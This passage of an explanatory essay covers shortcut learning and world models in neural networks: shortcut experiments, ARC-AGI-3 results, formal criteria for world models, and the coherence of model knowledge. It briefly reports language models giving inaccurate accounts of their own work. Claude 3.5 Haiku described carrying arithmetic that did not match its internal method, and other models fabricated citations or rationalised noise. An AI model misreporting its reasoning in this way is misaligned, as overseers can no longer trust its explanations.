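These constructions are exact, so for inputs up to the chosen length they have the same loss as step-by-step simulation under any distribution $q$. They aren't shortcuts in the sense of rules that fail when conditions change.

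Trained networks may not learn the exact version. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because the networks saw at most a million of the more than $10^{30}$ possible sequences.

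The same networks did worse on the switch task when ones were more or less common than in training, and their accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences. Errors also depended on the number of ones. A likely explanation is that the networks learned to count the ones but learned which totals are odd only for totals common in training. When ones and zeros are equally likely, only about 16 in a million sequences of 100 inputs contain more than 70 ones. If 80% of the inputs are ones, about 99% do.

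So a shortcut becomes harmful when it depends on a quantity that the training data cover incompletely. Here that quantity is the number of ones, which isn't part of the state. The switch is in the same position after 50 ones as after 52, so a step-by-step simulation would treat the two cases alike, but a network that counts has to learn the right answer for each.

Language models also mix shortcuts with general methods. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that calculate with features that resemble a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation described ordinary addition with carrying. The lookup is harmless if the combined method gives the right sum for every pair of numbers,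 but the model's explanation doesn't help to check whether this is true.

Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn the step-by-step solution by having them write out intermediate states and favour recent positions. These models kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences and when the proportion of 1s in the input changed. This suggests writing out steps can prevent some shortcuts, at least when training supplies the right steps.

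### Reasoning models and altered problems

In the synthetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), small models learned to compute $(a-b) \times c$ modulo 38, writing out the value of $a-b$ first. When $c$ was 0, 2 or 19, the models relied less on the intermediate step they had written. Ignoring that step is safe when $c$ is 0, because the answer is always 0, but when $c$ is 19 the answer could be either 0 or 19, depending on $a-b$.

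*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passes when the prompt contains a hint or the automatic checker has a loophole, but fails once the researchers remove the hint or loophole. This definition doesn't require judging whether the reasoning looks sound.

For mathematics problems without hints, researchers instead rewrite the problem. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a competition in which a model's correct answer counts as robust if the model also solves rewritten versions of the problem that have the same answer, and as spurious otherwise. The paper cites earlier findings that accuracy falls when researchers change a problem's numbers or add an irrelevant clause.

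In all 20 cases where two of four open models had robustness labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. They also agreed on all 11 problems in a comparison that included the larger gpt-oss-120b. The paper concludes that robustness behaves like a property of the problem, and predicts it from difficulty, measured by how long a reference model reasons. If so, some failures after a rewrite may show only that the problem was near the limit of the models' ability. However, models trained on similar data might also share shortcuts, and 20 comparisons are few, especially if most problems have the same label.

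Irrelevant details can lengthen a model's reasoning without changing its answer. *Social-R1* (2026) took 40 questions about social situations that both DeepSeek-R1 and its own smaller model had answered correctly, and added details that fitted the story but had no bearing on the answer. The two models kept comparable accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer chains of reasoning. *Social-R1* treats this as a weakness. The model may also have used the extra reasoning to establish that the details didn't matter, which would be evidence against a shortcut.

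Results for agents, which use tools over many steps, are less encouraging. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise to agents' tasks and found that, in most scenarios, models with explicit reasoning were less robust than models without it. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise, and sometimes made up explanations that made it seem sensible. So longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from irrelevant information.

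### Unfamiliar games

All of these tests alter a familiar kind of problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. People can solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

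By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. Scores are higher on setups adapted to a provider's models:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to all users, but not software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% is on the standard setup, so the adapted setup can't explain it. The same model does much better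 when it keeps its reasoning, so many of its failures on the standard setup probably come from lost information rather than an inability to work out the rules.

Trial and error doesn't explain the high scores either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, the model in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The model's notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its plans in a compact shorthand. One note gave the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything, which is the kind of information that determines what can happen next. In a separate setup where the model could run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed.

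This is strong evidence that the best current models don't depend only on correlations specific to tasks they already know. Not all recent models have this ability yet. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

It is less clear whether the best models would avoid a shortcut when one is available. A shortcut needs a cue that usually gives the right answer, as word overlap does in MultiNLI, and a new game with unknown rules offers few such cues. The path-star models learned to find the path once researchers removed the chance to copy, but they copied when they could. A model might likewise work out the rules of a new game and still be misled by an irrelevant clause in an ordinary mathematics problem. To find out, researchers would have to put misleading cues into the games, or give the strongest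 models the kind of altered problems that revealed shortcuts in weaker ones.

ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, welcomes the model's use of symbolic world models but considers their robustness the key open question. The model writes its notes as text and reads them back, so they aren't conclusive evidence of how its internal activity represents the game. Solving a task also doesn't guarantee consistency, since language models have solved seating puzzles and still failed tests of whether they treat equivalent seating arrangements alike.

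## What it means to have a world model, and a coherent one

Researchers who disagree about whether a network has a world model often mean different things by the term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes world models as internal simulators of an environment's structure and dynamics, but finds no consensus on what they fundamentally are or what they should predict. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), people now apply the label both to systems that predict the results of actions so that an agent can plan and to video generators that do not explicitly represent actions.

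The debate about shortcuts concerns the narrower question of what a network trained only to predict represents internally. Definitions of a world model in this sense still range from very weak to very strong.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

The talk *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) explains the range of world models by comparing models of the solar system. A reader can use a map of the planets' sizes and distances to work out facts that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show those future positions, but its construction fixes the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. Predicting that requires a simulator that computes how all the bodies attract one another. Mitchell's *LLMs and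 World Models, Part 1*, which summarises a blog post by Andreas on the same theme, ranks a lookup table of stored answers below the map.

Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. Models that let people answer more questions take more resources to build and run. In 2024 he placed language models between maps and orreries, and thought they might move towards simulators when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. The best models used these methods in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

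The definitions that researchers apply to networks form a similar range:

| What the definition requires | How to test it | Solar-system example |
|--|--|--|
| The network's activity encodes the state in a readable form | Train a probe | Where Mars is today |
| The network computes this encoding and uses it | Compare the probe with one on the raw input, then change the encoding and watch the output | Moving the encoded Mars changes the predicted night sky |
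| The network also represents how states change | Check whether it gets from one encoded state to the right next one | Where Mars will be in three weeks |
| The network can answer questions about causes | Ask about a change that never occurred in training | How Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier |

A system can meet the weakest definition without having much of a model. Andreas describes an experiment in which a language model read instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, and a probe predicted what each beaker contained. The probe was completely right for about 75% of the beakers, but someone who assumed that no beaker ever changes would be right for 63%. Later work found that remembering only which beakers had been emptied was enough to achieve most of the probe's accuracy.

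Mitchell points out that a map also needs someone to read it and work out the answer, and that it's unclear what does this inside a brain or a machine. In a network, the later layers would have to do it, which is why many researchers also require that the network use the encoding.

Stronger definitions come from cognitive science and classical AI. Mitchell quotes one that requires representations to preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as the agent's tasks need. Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, cites Turing's chess program of the late 1940s as an early example of a proper world model because it kept a model of the game and updated it after every move. A vague correlation between a network's activity and the board would fall far short of this standard.

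### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the weaker definitions into conditions that researchers can test. They consider only how a network represents the current state, and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their setting is a chain of functions:

$$W \xrightarrow{\;\alpha\;} X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} Z \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} Y$$

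For a robot vacuum cleaner, the world $W$ is the living room, and the observation function $\alpha$ is the camera, which produces the input $X$. We can split the robot's network in two at some layer. The first part, $f_1$, turns the image into internal activity $Z$, and the second part, $f_2$, turns that activity into motor commands $Y$.

The activity contains a world model $M$, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, if there are two functions, $\varphi$ from $W$ to $M$ and $g$ from $Z$ to $M$, such that for every state $w$ of the world

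$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big).$$

In words, reading the position off the network's activity gives the same result as measuring it in the room. If the robot is two metres from the door, $g$ has to give two metres.

This would be trivial to satisfy if any functions were allowed, because we could pick an arbitrary $g$ and define $\varphi$ as whatever comes out. A very complicated $g$ could also do the computation itself, as an overly flexible probe can. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For $g$, the class might be linear functions or the value of a single neuron. For $\varphi$, it's often just the functions that people can understand, though Li and colleagues admit this is vague.

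Further conditions rule out models that are present for uninteresting reasons.

**Learned.** A world model is learned if no function as simple as the one that reads it from the network's activity can read it directly from the input. In the light switch example from the previous section, suppose the light starts off and there are only two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where 1 is a press. The light ends up on if exactly one of them is 1. A linear function $ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ that gives 0 for no presses and 1 for either single press must have $c = 0$ and $a = b = 1$, so it gives 2 for two presses instead of 0. If a linear probe can read the light's state from the network's activity, the network must have computed something beyond a linear function of the inputs. Finding the number of presses in the activity wouldn't show this, because that number is $x_1 + x_2$, which is already linear in the inputs.

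**Emergent.** A world model is emergent if no simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to report whether the light is on must contain the answer in some layer, so that representation isn't emergent. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

**Causal.** The model also has to affect what the network does. Let $h$ pick out some aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left. The model is causal if some function $\varphi_2$ predicts that aspect from the model alone:

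$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

The aspect has to vary, since a constant is trivial to predict. If $\varphi_2$ predicts the entire output, the model is causally complete. Li and colleagues expect this only in small artificial tasks. They also recommend testing the equation on activity that ordinary inputs don't produce, which is what an intervention does.

Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately. Li and colleagues accept that a probe can be evidence of a world model if it does much better than chance, even when it is far from perfect. The world model would then explain only part of the network's behaviour, and heuristics might explain the rest. A world model can also be local, meaning the equations hold only for some states of the world. They speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

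### The sentiment neuron

Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons matched the best systems of the time at predicting whether a review was positive or negative.

| Symbol | Meaning in this example |
|--|--|
| $W$ | the world in which people write reviews, including their feelings |
| $\alpha$ | writing and collecting the reviews |
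| $X$ | the text of a review |
| $Z$ | the activity of the network's neurons |
| $Y$ | the prediction of the next character |
| $M$ | the writer's sentiment |
| $\varphi$ | a person's judgement of the sentiment |
| $g$ | reading the value of one particular neuron |

Here $g$ is about as simple as a function can be. An equally simple function of the input would depend on only one character, which isn't enough to tell whether a review is positive, so the model counts as learned. It also counts as emergent, because the probability of any one next character isn't enough to tell the sentiment either.

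Radford and colleagues tested whether the network's model of sentiment was causal by fixing the neuron's value while the network generated text. People judged the text to be negative when the value was 0 and positive when it was 1. The model is therefore causal with respect to the sentiment of the output. It isn't causally complete, because knowing that a review is positive isn't enough to predict its next character.

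The verdict depends on which functions count as simple. If the input were a list of word counts and weighted sums counted as simple, a weighted sum of the counts for words like "excellent" and "broken" would give a fair estimate of the sentiment, and the neuron would seem less impressive. To check whether $f_1$ does anything substantial, Li and colleagues suggest replacing it with a random function and seeing whether an equally simple $g$ can still recover the model.

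It's also debatable what the neuron models. The table gives $M$ as the writer's sentiment, but the people who judge it see only the text. If a paid reviewer praises a product they dislike, the judges' label and the neuron's activation will probably both indicate positive sentiment. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the neuron models the sentiment the text expresses, which usually matches the writer's.

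### A perfect lookup table

A program that stores every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves, with the resulting board and the best reply to each, would never make a mistake. Li and colleagues discuss a table that predicts the next board in this way, and consider it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

Suppose X takes the top-left corner, O takes the centre, and X takes the bottom-right corner. X could also have taken the two corners in the opposite order and reached the same position. The table has a separate row for each order, and its replies agree only because someone filled in both rows correctly. If we change the reply in one row, the reply in the other stays the same. If a program instead works out the position first and then chooses a reply to it, changing that reply changes it for both orders.

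No test of their answers could distinguish the programs, because the table covers every game. Under definitions based on behaviour alone, such as the automaton-based one of Vafa and colleagues, the table therefore has a perfect world model.

The criteria based on internal activity exclude the table only if we apply them carefully. Suppose $Z$ has one unit for each row, which is 1 when that row matches the moves so far and 0 otherwise. A linear $g$ can then give the right board every time using separate weights for each row, but those weights just copy the table. The check with a random function detects this, because $g$ could do equally well if we shuffled which unit belongs to which sequence.

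For larger domains, behaviour is better evidence because a complete lookup table is impossible. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12. He argues that language models aren't just lookup tables, citing an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a model sixty pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. They also tried shifting all the pairings systematically, so that each was wrong but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, although remembering the usual names would not have helped.

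A defender of the lookup view could reply that language models retrieve the nearest stored example instead of an exact match. A translation program might handle the new word "kitty" by matching it to "kitten", which shares some of its letter pairs. Yetman answers that the program must represent letter pairs to compare the words, so retrieving the nearest match is a way of using representations rather than an alternative to them. That seems right, but the conclusion is modest, because a program can represent letter pairs without having a model of cats.

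### Geography in word counts

A world model may also be present in the data already. Words about the same region tend to occur in the same texts, so counts of how often words occur together contain some geographic information. Li and colleagues point out that fairly simple linear methods can extract it. So although Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could linearly read the locations of places from a language model's activity, this is not enough to show that the model of geography was learned in the sense defined above.

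Marcus, in *muddles about models*, goes further, arguing that correlating the locations of cities with what people write about them is no substitute for a map. He notes that the resulting map placed dozens of cities in the Atlantic. Those errors make it inaccurate, but it could still be a map. His point about correlation is more serious, because a probe can succeed even if the network never uses the locations, for instance to work out which of two cities is closer to a third.

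The network received text one passage at a time, so training still had to extract the pattern from many passages. But the counts show that extracting it takes little more than counting, so a readable map is weak evidence of anything more sophisticated.

Physical measurements can cause the same problem. By Takens's theorem, $2n + 1$ successive measurements of one quantity are enough, under mild conditions, to reconstruct the state of a system with $n$ dimensions. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, so $n = 2$, and five successive angles are enough. A network that receives these angles might encode the speed, but it was already implicit in the input.

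### When does an internal state represent something?

Philosophers ask the related question of when an internal state represents a feature of the world instead of merely correlating with it. Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation and illustrates them with a paper map of Toronto.

The state $R$ has to carry information about the feature $z$. Formally, the mutual information must be greater than zero:

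$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z) > 0$$

Here $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about $R$, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known. This condition alone is very weak, since the map also carries information about the ink available at the print shop without being a model of that ink.

The system must also be able to exploit the information. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilt milk doesn't meet this condition. Doing so must enable robust behaviour, which survives small changes in circumstances. Finally, the state must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. This excludes the ink, because nothing the map's owner does depends on it.

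Probes and interventions can provide evidence for most of this, so Yetman's account fits well with the criteria of Li and colleagues. He also warns that a state may contribute to the output even if removing it changes nothing, because networks often have redundancy. Similarly, if a grease fire and a lightning strike both set a house alight, preventing only one of them won't save it.

Yetman doesn't require representations to be accurate or to lead to success. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who stays on the highways, and a perfect map will reliably mislead someone who holds the compass backwards. Behaviour also doesn't show whether a driver has a map at all. In another of Yetman's examples, a driver called Maha reaches her children's school from a new starting point. She might have a map, but she might also have tried every route,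 or turned right at every junction in a town where that happens to lead to the school.

This matters for shortcuts because a rule like turning right can be robust in one town and useless in another. Yetman applies the point to BERT's word-overlap rule, which works on datasets like MultiNLI but fails on HANS. He concludes that whether BERT's behaviour is robust depends on what we want to explain. The rule can explain BERT's high score on datasets like MultiNLI, but it doesn't justify saying that BERT understands entailment. So a network that takes a shortcut may well have a genuine representation, but of a different feature from the one its designers intended.

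### Coherence, accuracy, completeness and use

A coherent world model treats inputs alike when they lead to the same state, tells different states apart, and applies the same rules across tasks. Coherence is separate from whether the model is accurate, how much of the world it covers, and whether the network uses it.

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie in that order along a straight road, and a network stores the distances between them in kilometres.

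| | A to B | B to C | A to C | Coherent? | Total error |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| True distances | 5 | 7 | 12 | yes | 0 |
| Network 1 | 6 | 8 | 14 | yes | 4 |
| Network 2 | 5 | 7 | 13 | no | 1 |
| Network 3 | 5 | – | – | yes | 0 |

The first network gets every distance wrong, but its distances describe a possible road. The second gets only one wrong, but no three towns could be 5, 7 and 13 kilometres apart, because the trip through B would be shorter than the direct distance. The third is accurate and coherent but incomplete. Any of the three could also store these distances but base its answers on something else.

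A network that answered every possible question correctly would also be consistent, because its answers would all describe the same world. An incoherent model must therefore be wrong somewhere, but a test can miss the errors. The second network would get a perfect score on a test that covered only neighbouring towns. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* reports a real case in which a model gave nearly perfect directions in New York, although the street map implied by its routes contained many streets that don't exist.

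Judging coherence also requires the right description of the state. Two chess positions can have the same pieces on the same squares, but if the king has moved and returned in one of them, castling is no longer legal there. A network that treated the two positions alike would be incoherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, separate these qualities in a similar way. They propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for counting an internal state as something like a belief, and they draw on experiments that show the limits of using a single criterion. Yetman describes one such experiment, in which the two researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activity of a LLaMA model. The probes classified 72% to 97% of the statements correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some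 cases to below chance.

An encoding of truth should give opposite values to a statement and its negation, so the probes had not found one. This doesn't show that the network itself is incoherent, because the probes may have learned a shortcut too, using some other feature that correlated with truth in their training examples.

Andreas gives the example of researchers changing a language model's activity so that it names Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple. The edit doesn't make matching changes to what the model represents about the companies. Andreas compares this to tearing a piece out of a map, pasting it somewhere else, and expecting the rest of the map to adjust. Because the researchers caused the contradiction, it isn't evidence that the model was inconsistent before the edit. But it does suggest that the model stores related facts separately, with nothing that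 automatically keeps them consistent.

### Compact rules among heuristics

A network can avoid some inconsistencies by replacing separate facts with a general procedure that unifies them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this principled understanding, the highest of three tiers. At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a network connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. At the middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, a network connects such features into facts, such as which city the bridge is in, and may update them as things change. Their example of updating is a network that tracks the board in the game Othello.

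Their main example of a rule is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. To add 55 and 71, it effectively rotates 55 steps and then 71 more, which takes it past the starting point to 13.

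Rotating 71 steps and then 55 leads to the same place as rotating 55 and then 71. A memorised list, like the tic-tac-toe table, would need a separate entry for each order, and one of them could be wrong. A compact rule therefore provides some coherence automatically. The rule can still be wrong, since rotations around a circle of the wrong size, such as 112 steps, would be just as consistent.

Large language models rarely work this neatly. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised text, shallow heuristics and general rules operate in parallel. Researchers studying syllogisms found a mechanism that processed logical form correctly, but others that responded to content could override it, so the models applied the right rule inconsistently. For example, they were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally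 valid one about apples being fruits.

Some of the mechanisms seem separable. Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few kinds of input. The model got worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

### Do people meet the standard?

People aren't fully coherent either, so nobody would have a world model if it had to be a single consistent description of everything. Many people assume that Reno is east of Los Angeles because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is farther west. People also switch between models that contradict each other. They can treat the Earth as flat when they go for a walk, but not when they plan a long flight. Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid in some calculations and as a collection of molecules in others.

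Switching between partial models does no harm if each is used where it works and they agree where they overlap. For example, both models of water should predict the same pressure at the bottom of a glass. A language network's models of logic fail this test when the plausibility of the premises affects whether the network accepts a valid argument. People tend to make this mistake too, so it doesn't by itself distinguish networks from humans.

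Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on heuristics, but argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They see little sign of such central control in language models, and conclude that good performance alone isn't a reason to trust a model as we would trust a person with a principled understanding. This compares people at their most reflective with models that may be answering immediately. Someone who gets Reno's location wrong will usually correct the mistake after looking at a map. A fair comparison would also give the model time to check its work, and the best models of 2026 can write down rules and test their own predictions. It is harder to tell how reliably they notice a conflict between two of their own heuristics, because scores on ordinary tasks don't measure this.

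## The argument from shortcuts to incoherence

A network that relies on one shortcut might rely on thousands, each suited to its own corner of the training data. Some critics of language models think that nothing would then keep these rules consistent with each other. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Training rewards a network only for predicting well on the training distribution.
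2. The features that are easiest to learn earn most of that reward.
3. Gradient descent learns those features first, and then has little reason to replace them.
4. Features that a network learned for separate contexts need not agree.

The conclusion is that the network holds fragments that conflict off-distribution, instead of a coherent world model.

This doesn't quite follow, because premise 4 allows conflicts but doesn't guarantee any. Two surveyors who map neighbouring valleys independently will still agree about the ridge between them if both maps are accurate. A conflict arises only if at least one fragment is wrong about something that another gets right. Shortcuts make this likely, because a shortcut fails in some cases where the intended rule would succeed. If the network has learned the intended rule in some other context, it has two different answers to the same question.

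### Fragments, or no model at all

*LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a forum post that discusses GPT-3.5, gives one version of the argument. It accepts that nobody can use a single model for everything, so a coherent reasoner also has to know which model applies. For example, a physics exam question might give an object's mass, volume, temperature, velocity and position, and ask how much energy it transfers when it hits the ground. Good students see that this is a ballistics problem and ignore the irrelevant numbers. Weaker students look for an equation that contains the given variables.

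The post compares a language model to an improvising actor who changes character with the conversation. The model has learned many implicit models of the world from many kinds of writers, and it switches between them without clear boundaries between, for instance, fantasy and reality. On this account, a model invents a citation because the character it is playing would give one.

When a reader asked in the comments whether language models have a world model, the author replied that they contain implicit models, but that together these are "a bunch of fragments". So this version of the argument accepts that the models exist but denies that they are coherent.

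The same reader disputed the evidence. GPT-3.5's answer to a question about a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books, referred to "the Harry Potter universe", so the model had apparently distinguished fiction from fact. The reader blamed fabricated answers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce the kind those people prefer. If raters prefer an attempt to "I don't know", the model learns to make up answers. A fabricated citation would then be evidence of what the raters rewarded, and only weak evidence of conflicting representations.

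The reader also suggested that a model that happens to pick a wrong word may go on to write whatever usually follows such a mistake. The author agreed that generating one token at a time was part of the problem. Neither offered an experiment, but their explanations make different predictions. If RLHF causes the problem, a model should fabricate less before RLHF than after it. If the fragments come from pre-training, the model should contradict itself both before and after RLHF.

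In his essay on the failure to induce robust models, Marcus makes the stronger claim that language models never form proper world models, with a possible exception for the game Othello. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of some set of entities. ChatGPT described the actor Harry Shearer as British on some days and American on others, although Wikipedia correctly gives his birthplace as Los Angeles.

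His best example is from chess, where ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight but made that move in an actual game. This is better evidence of incoherence than an ordinary mistake, because the model broke a rule it stated correctly in another context. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher also got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves within a few turns, so lack of time to reason doesn't explain all such failures.

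These examples come from models that are well over a year old. The best models of late 2026 tracked positions and rules in writing while playing games that were new to them, so "never" is too strong for a model that can take notes. Such notes don't establish whether the model's internal activity is equally orderly.

### Are the premises true?

Premise 1 is true of pre-training but not of later stages, which also reward things like pleasing a rater. Even for pre-training, it doesn't establish a bias against world models, because the loss depends only on the predictions and not on whether the network uses a world model to make them. Any such bias has to come from premises 2 and 3.

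The experiments on simplicity and availability support premise 2, but a model that relies on the easiest features may still have a high loss. Marcus notes that White has only 20 possible first moves, and that databases contain many games with the popular replies, so a model can predict opening moves from their frequency alone. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, few of which have occurred before, and Marcus uses this to explain why language models get lost there. For the same reason, a network trained only on chess would have a high loss on most of each long game until it found a better method, such as tracking the pieces. Chess is a tiny part of a general language model's training text, so a high loss on it barely affects the average. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a general model's knowledge of chess than for a chess network's.

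Premise 3 has clear counterexamples. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 first memorised its training examples and only later learned a general rule. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a similar sequence in an experiment by Charles Jin at MIT, who trained a language model on programs that control a simple robot. Early in training, the model produced random instructions. Halfway through, its programs were grammatical but didn't control the robot properly. About three-quarters of the way through, it began to write correct programs for more than 90% of prompts.

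In Jin's experiment, grammar alone left the model with many errors to correct. But when an early feature predicts nearly everything, as the red arrows do in the chess book, few errors remain to drive further learning, and premise 3 is much more plausible. The model may also keep its earlier features when it learns a later rule. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, quoted in Communications of the ACM, thinks that language models contain partial hypotheses about how some parts of the world work, alongside shallower heuristics.

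Premise 4 depends on how separate the contexts are. A network uses many of the same parameters for all its inputs, and a single text can combine several contexts. For example, an annotated chess game contains both rules and moves, so a network that represents the two inconsistently may predict it badly. But the queen that jumped over a knight suggests that training doesn't always remove such inconsistencies. Fragments that differ only in detail, like the two models of water, do no harm.

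### When one rule costs less than many

The most important objection concerns premises 2 and 4 together. If the training data are varied enough, learning the structure as a single shared rule may be easier than learning many local rules. A simple counting example shows when this happens.

Suppose 50 towns lie along an east–west road, and each training question asks how far east of one town another lies. A network could store every answer as a separate fact, or it could store each town's position on a map and subtract. Suppose each stored number takes 10 bits, and the procedure for looking up two positions and subtracting them takes 500. The map and the procedure together then take 50 × 10 + 500 = 1,000 bits.

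The network could also keep five regional maps, each with its own starting point. If neighbouring regions share a border town, four towns appear on two maps, and the total is 54 × 10 + 500 = 1,040 bits. (Four of the regions have 11 towns and one has 10.)

| Training questions cover | Different pairs | Separate facts | Five regional maps | One map |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Neighbouring towns only | 49 | 490 bits | 1,040 bits | 1,000 bits |
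| Any two towns in the same region | 265 | 2,650 bits | 1,040 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Any two towns | 1,225 | 12,250 bits | not sufficient | 1,000 bits |

Storing separate facts takes the least memory when the questions are only about neighbouring towns, even if the same 49 questions are repeated a million times. When the questions can be about any two towns, the single map takes less than a tenth as much memory as the facts. The map is also automatically coherent, because the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C always equals the distance from A to C.

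In the middle row, maps clearly beat separate facts, but one map beats five by only 40 bits. A network with five maps would get every training question right, but given two towns in different regions, it might subtract positions measured from different starting points. The result would contradict the distances to and from the border town, which it had learned correctly. Variety within each context makes the network coherent there, but it needs data that connect the contexts to be coherent across them.

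The bit counts in this example are invented. Gradient descent doesn't minimise bits directly, although Kasetty and colleagues found that networks learned features in roughly the order that compression predicts. A rule that takes few bits to describe can also be hard to find. In the path-star task, working backwards from the goal is a short procedure, but models that could copy most of the answer never learned it. A more direct test of the objection is to train networks on either random or shortest routes through the same city and compare the maps they learn.

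### What good performance requires

Other researchers set training aside and ask what a system must contain if it performs well. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem about regulators, which are systems that keep another system under control. According to its abstract, a regulator that does its job as well and as simply as possible must have the same structure as the system it controls. Trained networks rarely meet either condition, since they seldom perform optimally and one with billions of parameters is unlikely to be the simplest that does the job.

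Even where the conditions hold, the result is weaker than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, and the response could be the same for every state. If leaving a heater on all day keeps a room at the right temperature, "always on" would count as a model of the room. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the definition of an internal model covers systems that don't use one.

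Richens and Everitt proved a more demanding theorem about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They describe the environment with a causal model, which specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. They make four main assumptions:

- The agent does well after every shift in a large set, which includes fixing any variable at any value and random mixtures of such changes.
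- The agent knows which shift has happened. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to work out the shift for itself.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, as when a classifier labels a photograph.
- No single decision rule is best whatever the environment is like.

Under these assumptions, for almost all decision problems, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the score. If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the reconstruction has errors proportional to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

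The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor has to discharge patients or keep them in hospital without examining them, and scores 1 for discharging a healthy patient or keeping an ill one, and 0 otherwise. In ward A, every patient has received a drug, and an unknown fraction $p$ are healthy. In ward B, everyone is ill. The doctor learns only that a patient comes from ward A with probability $q$ and otherwise from ward B. The patient is healthy with probability $qp$, so the best choice changes from keeping to discharging when $qp$ passes one half. At that point,

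$$p = \frac{1}{2q}.$$

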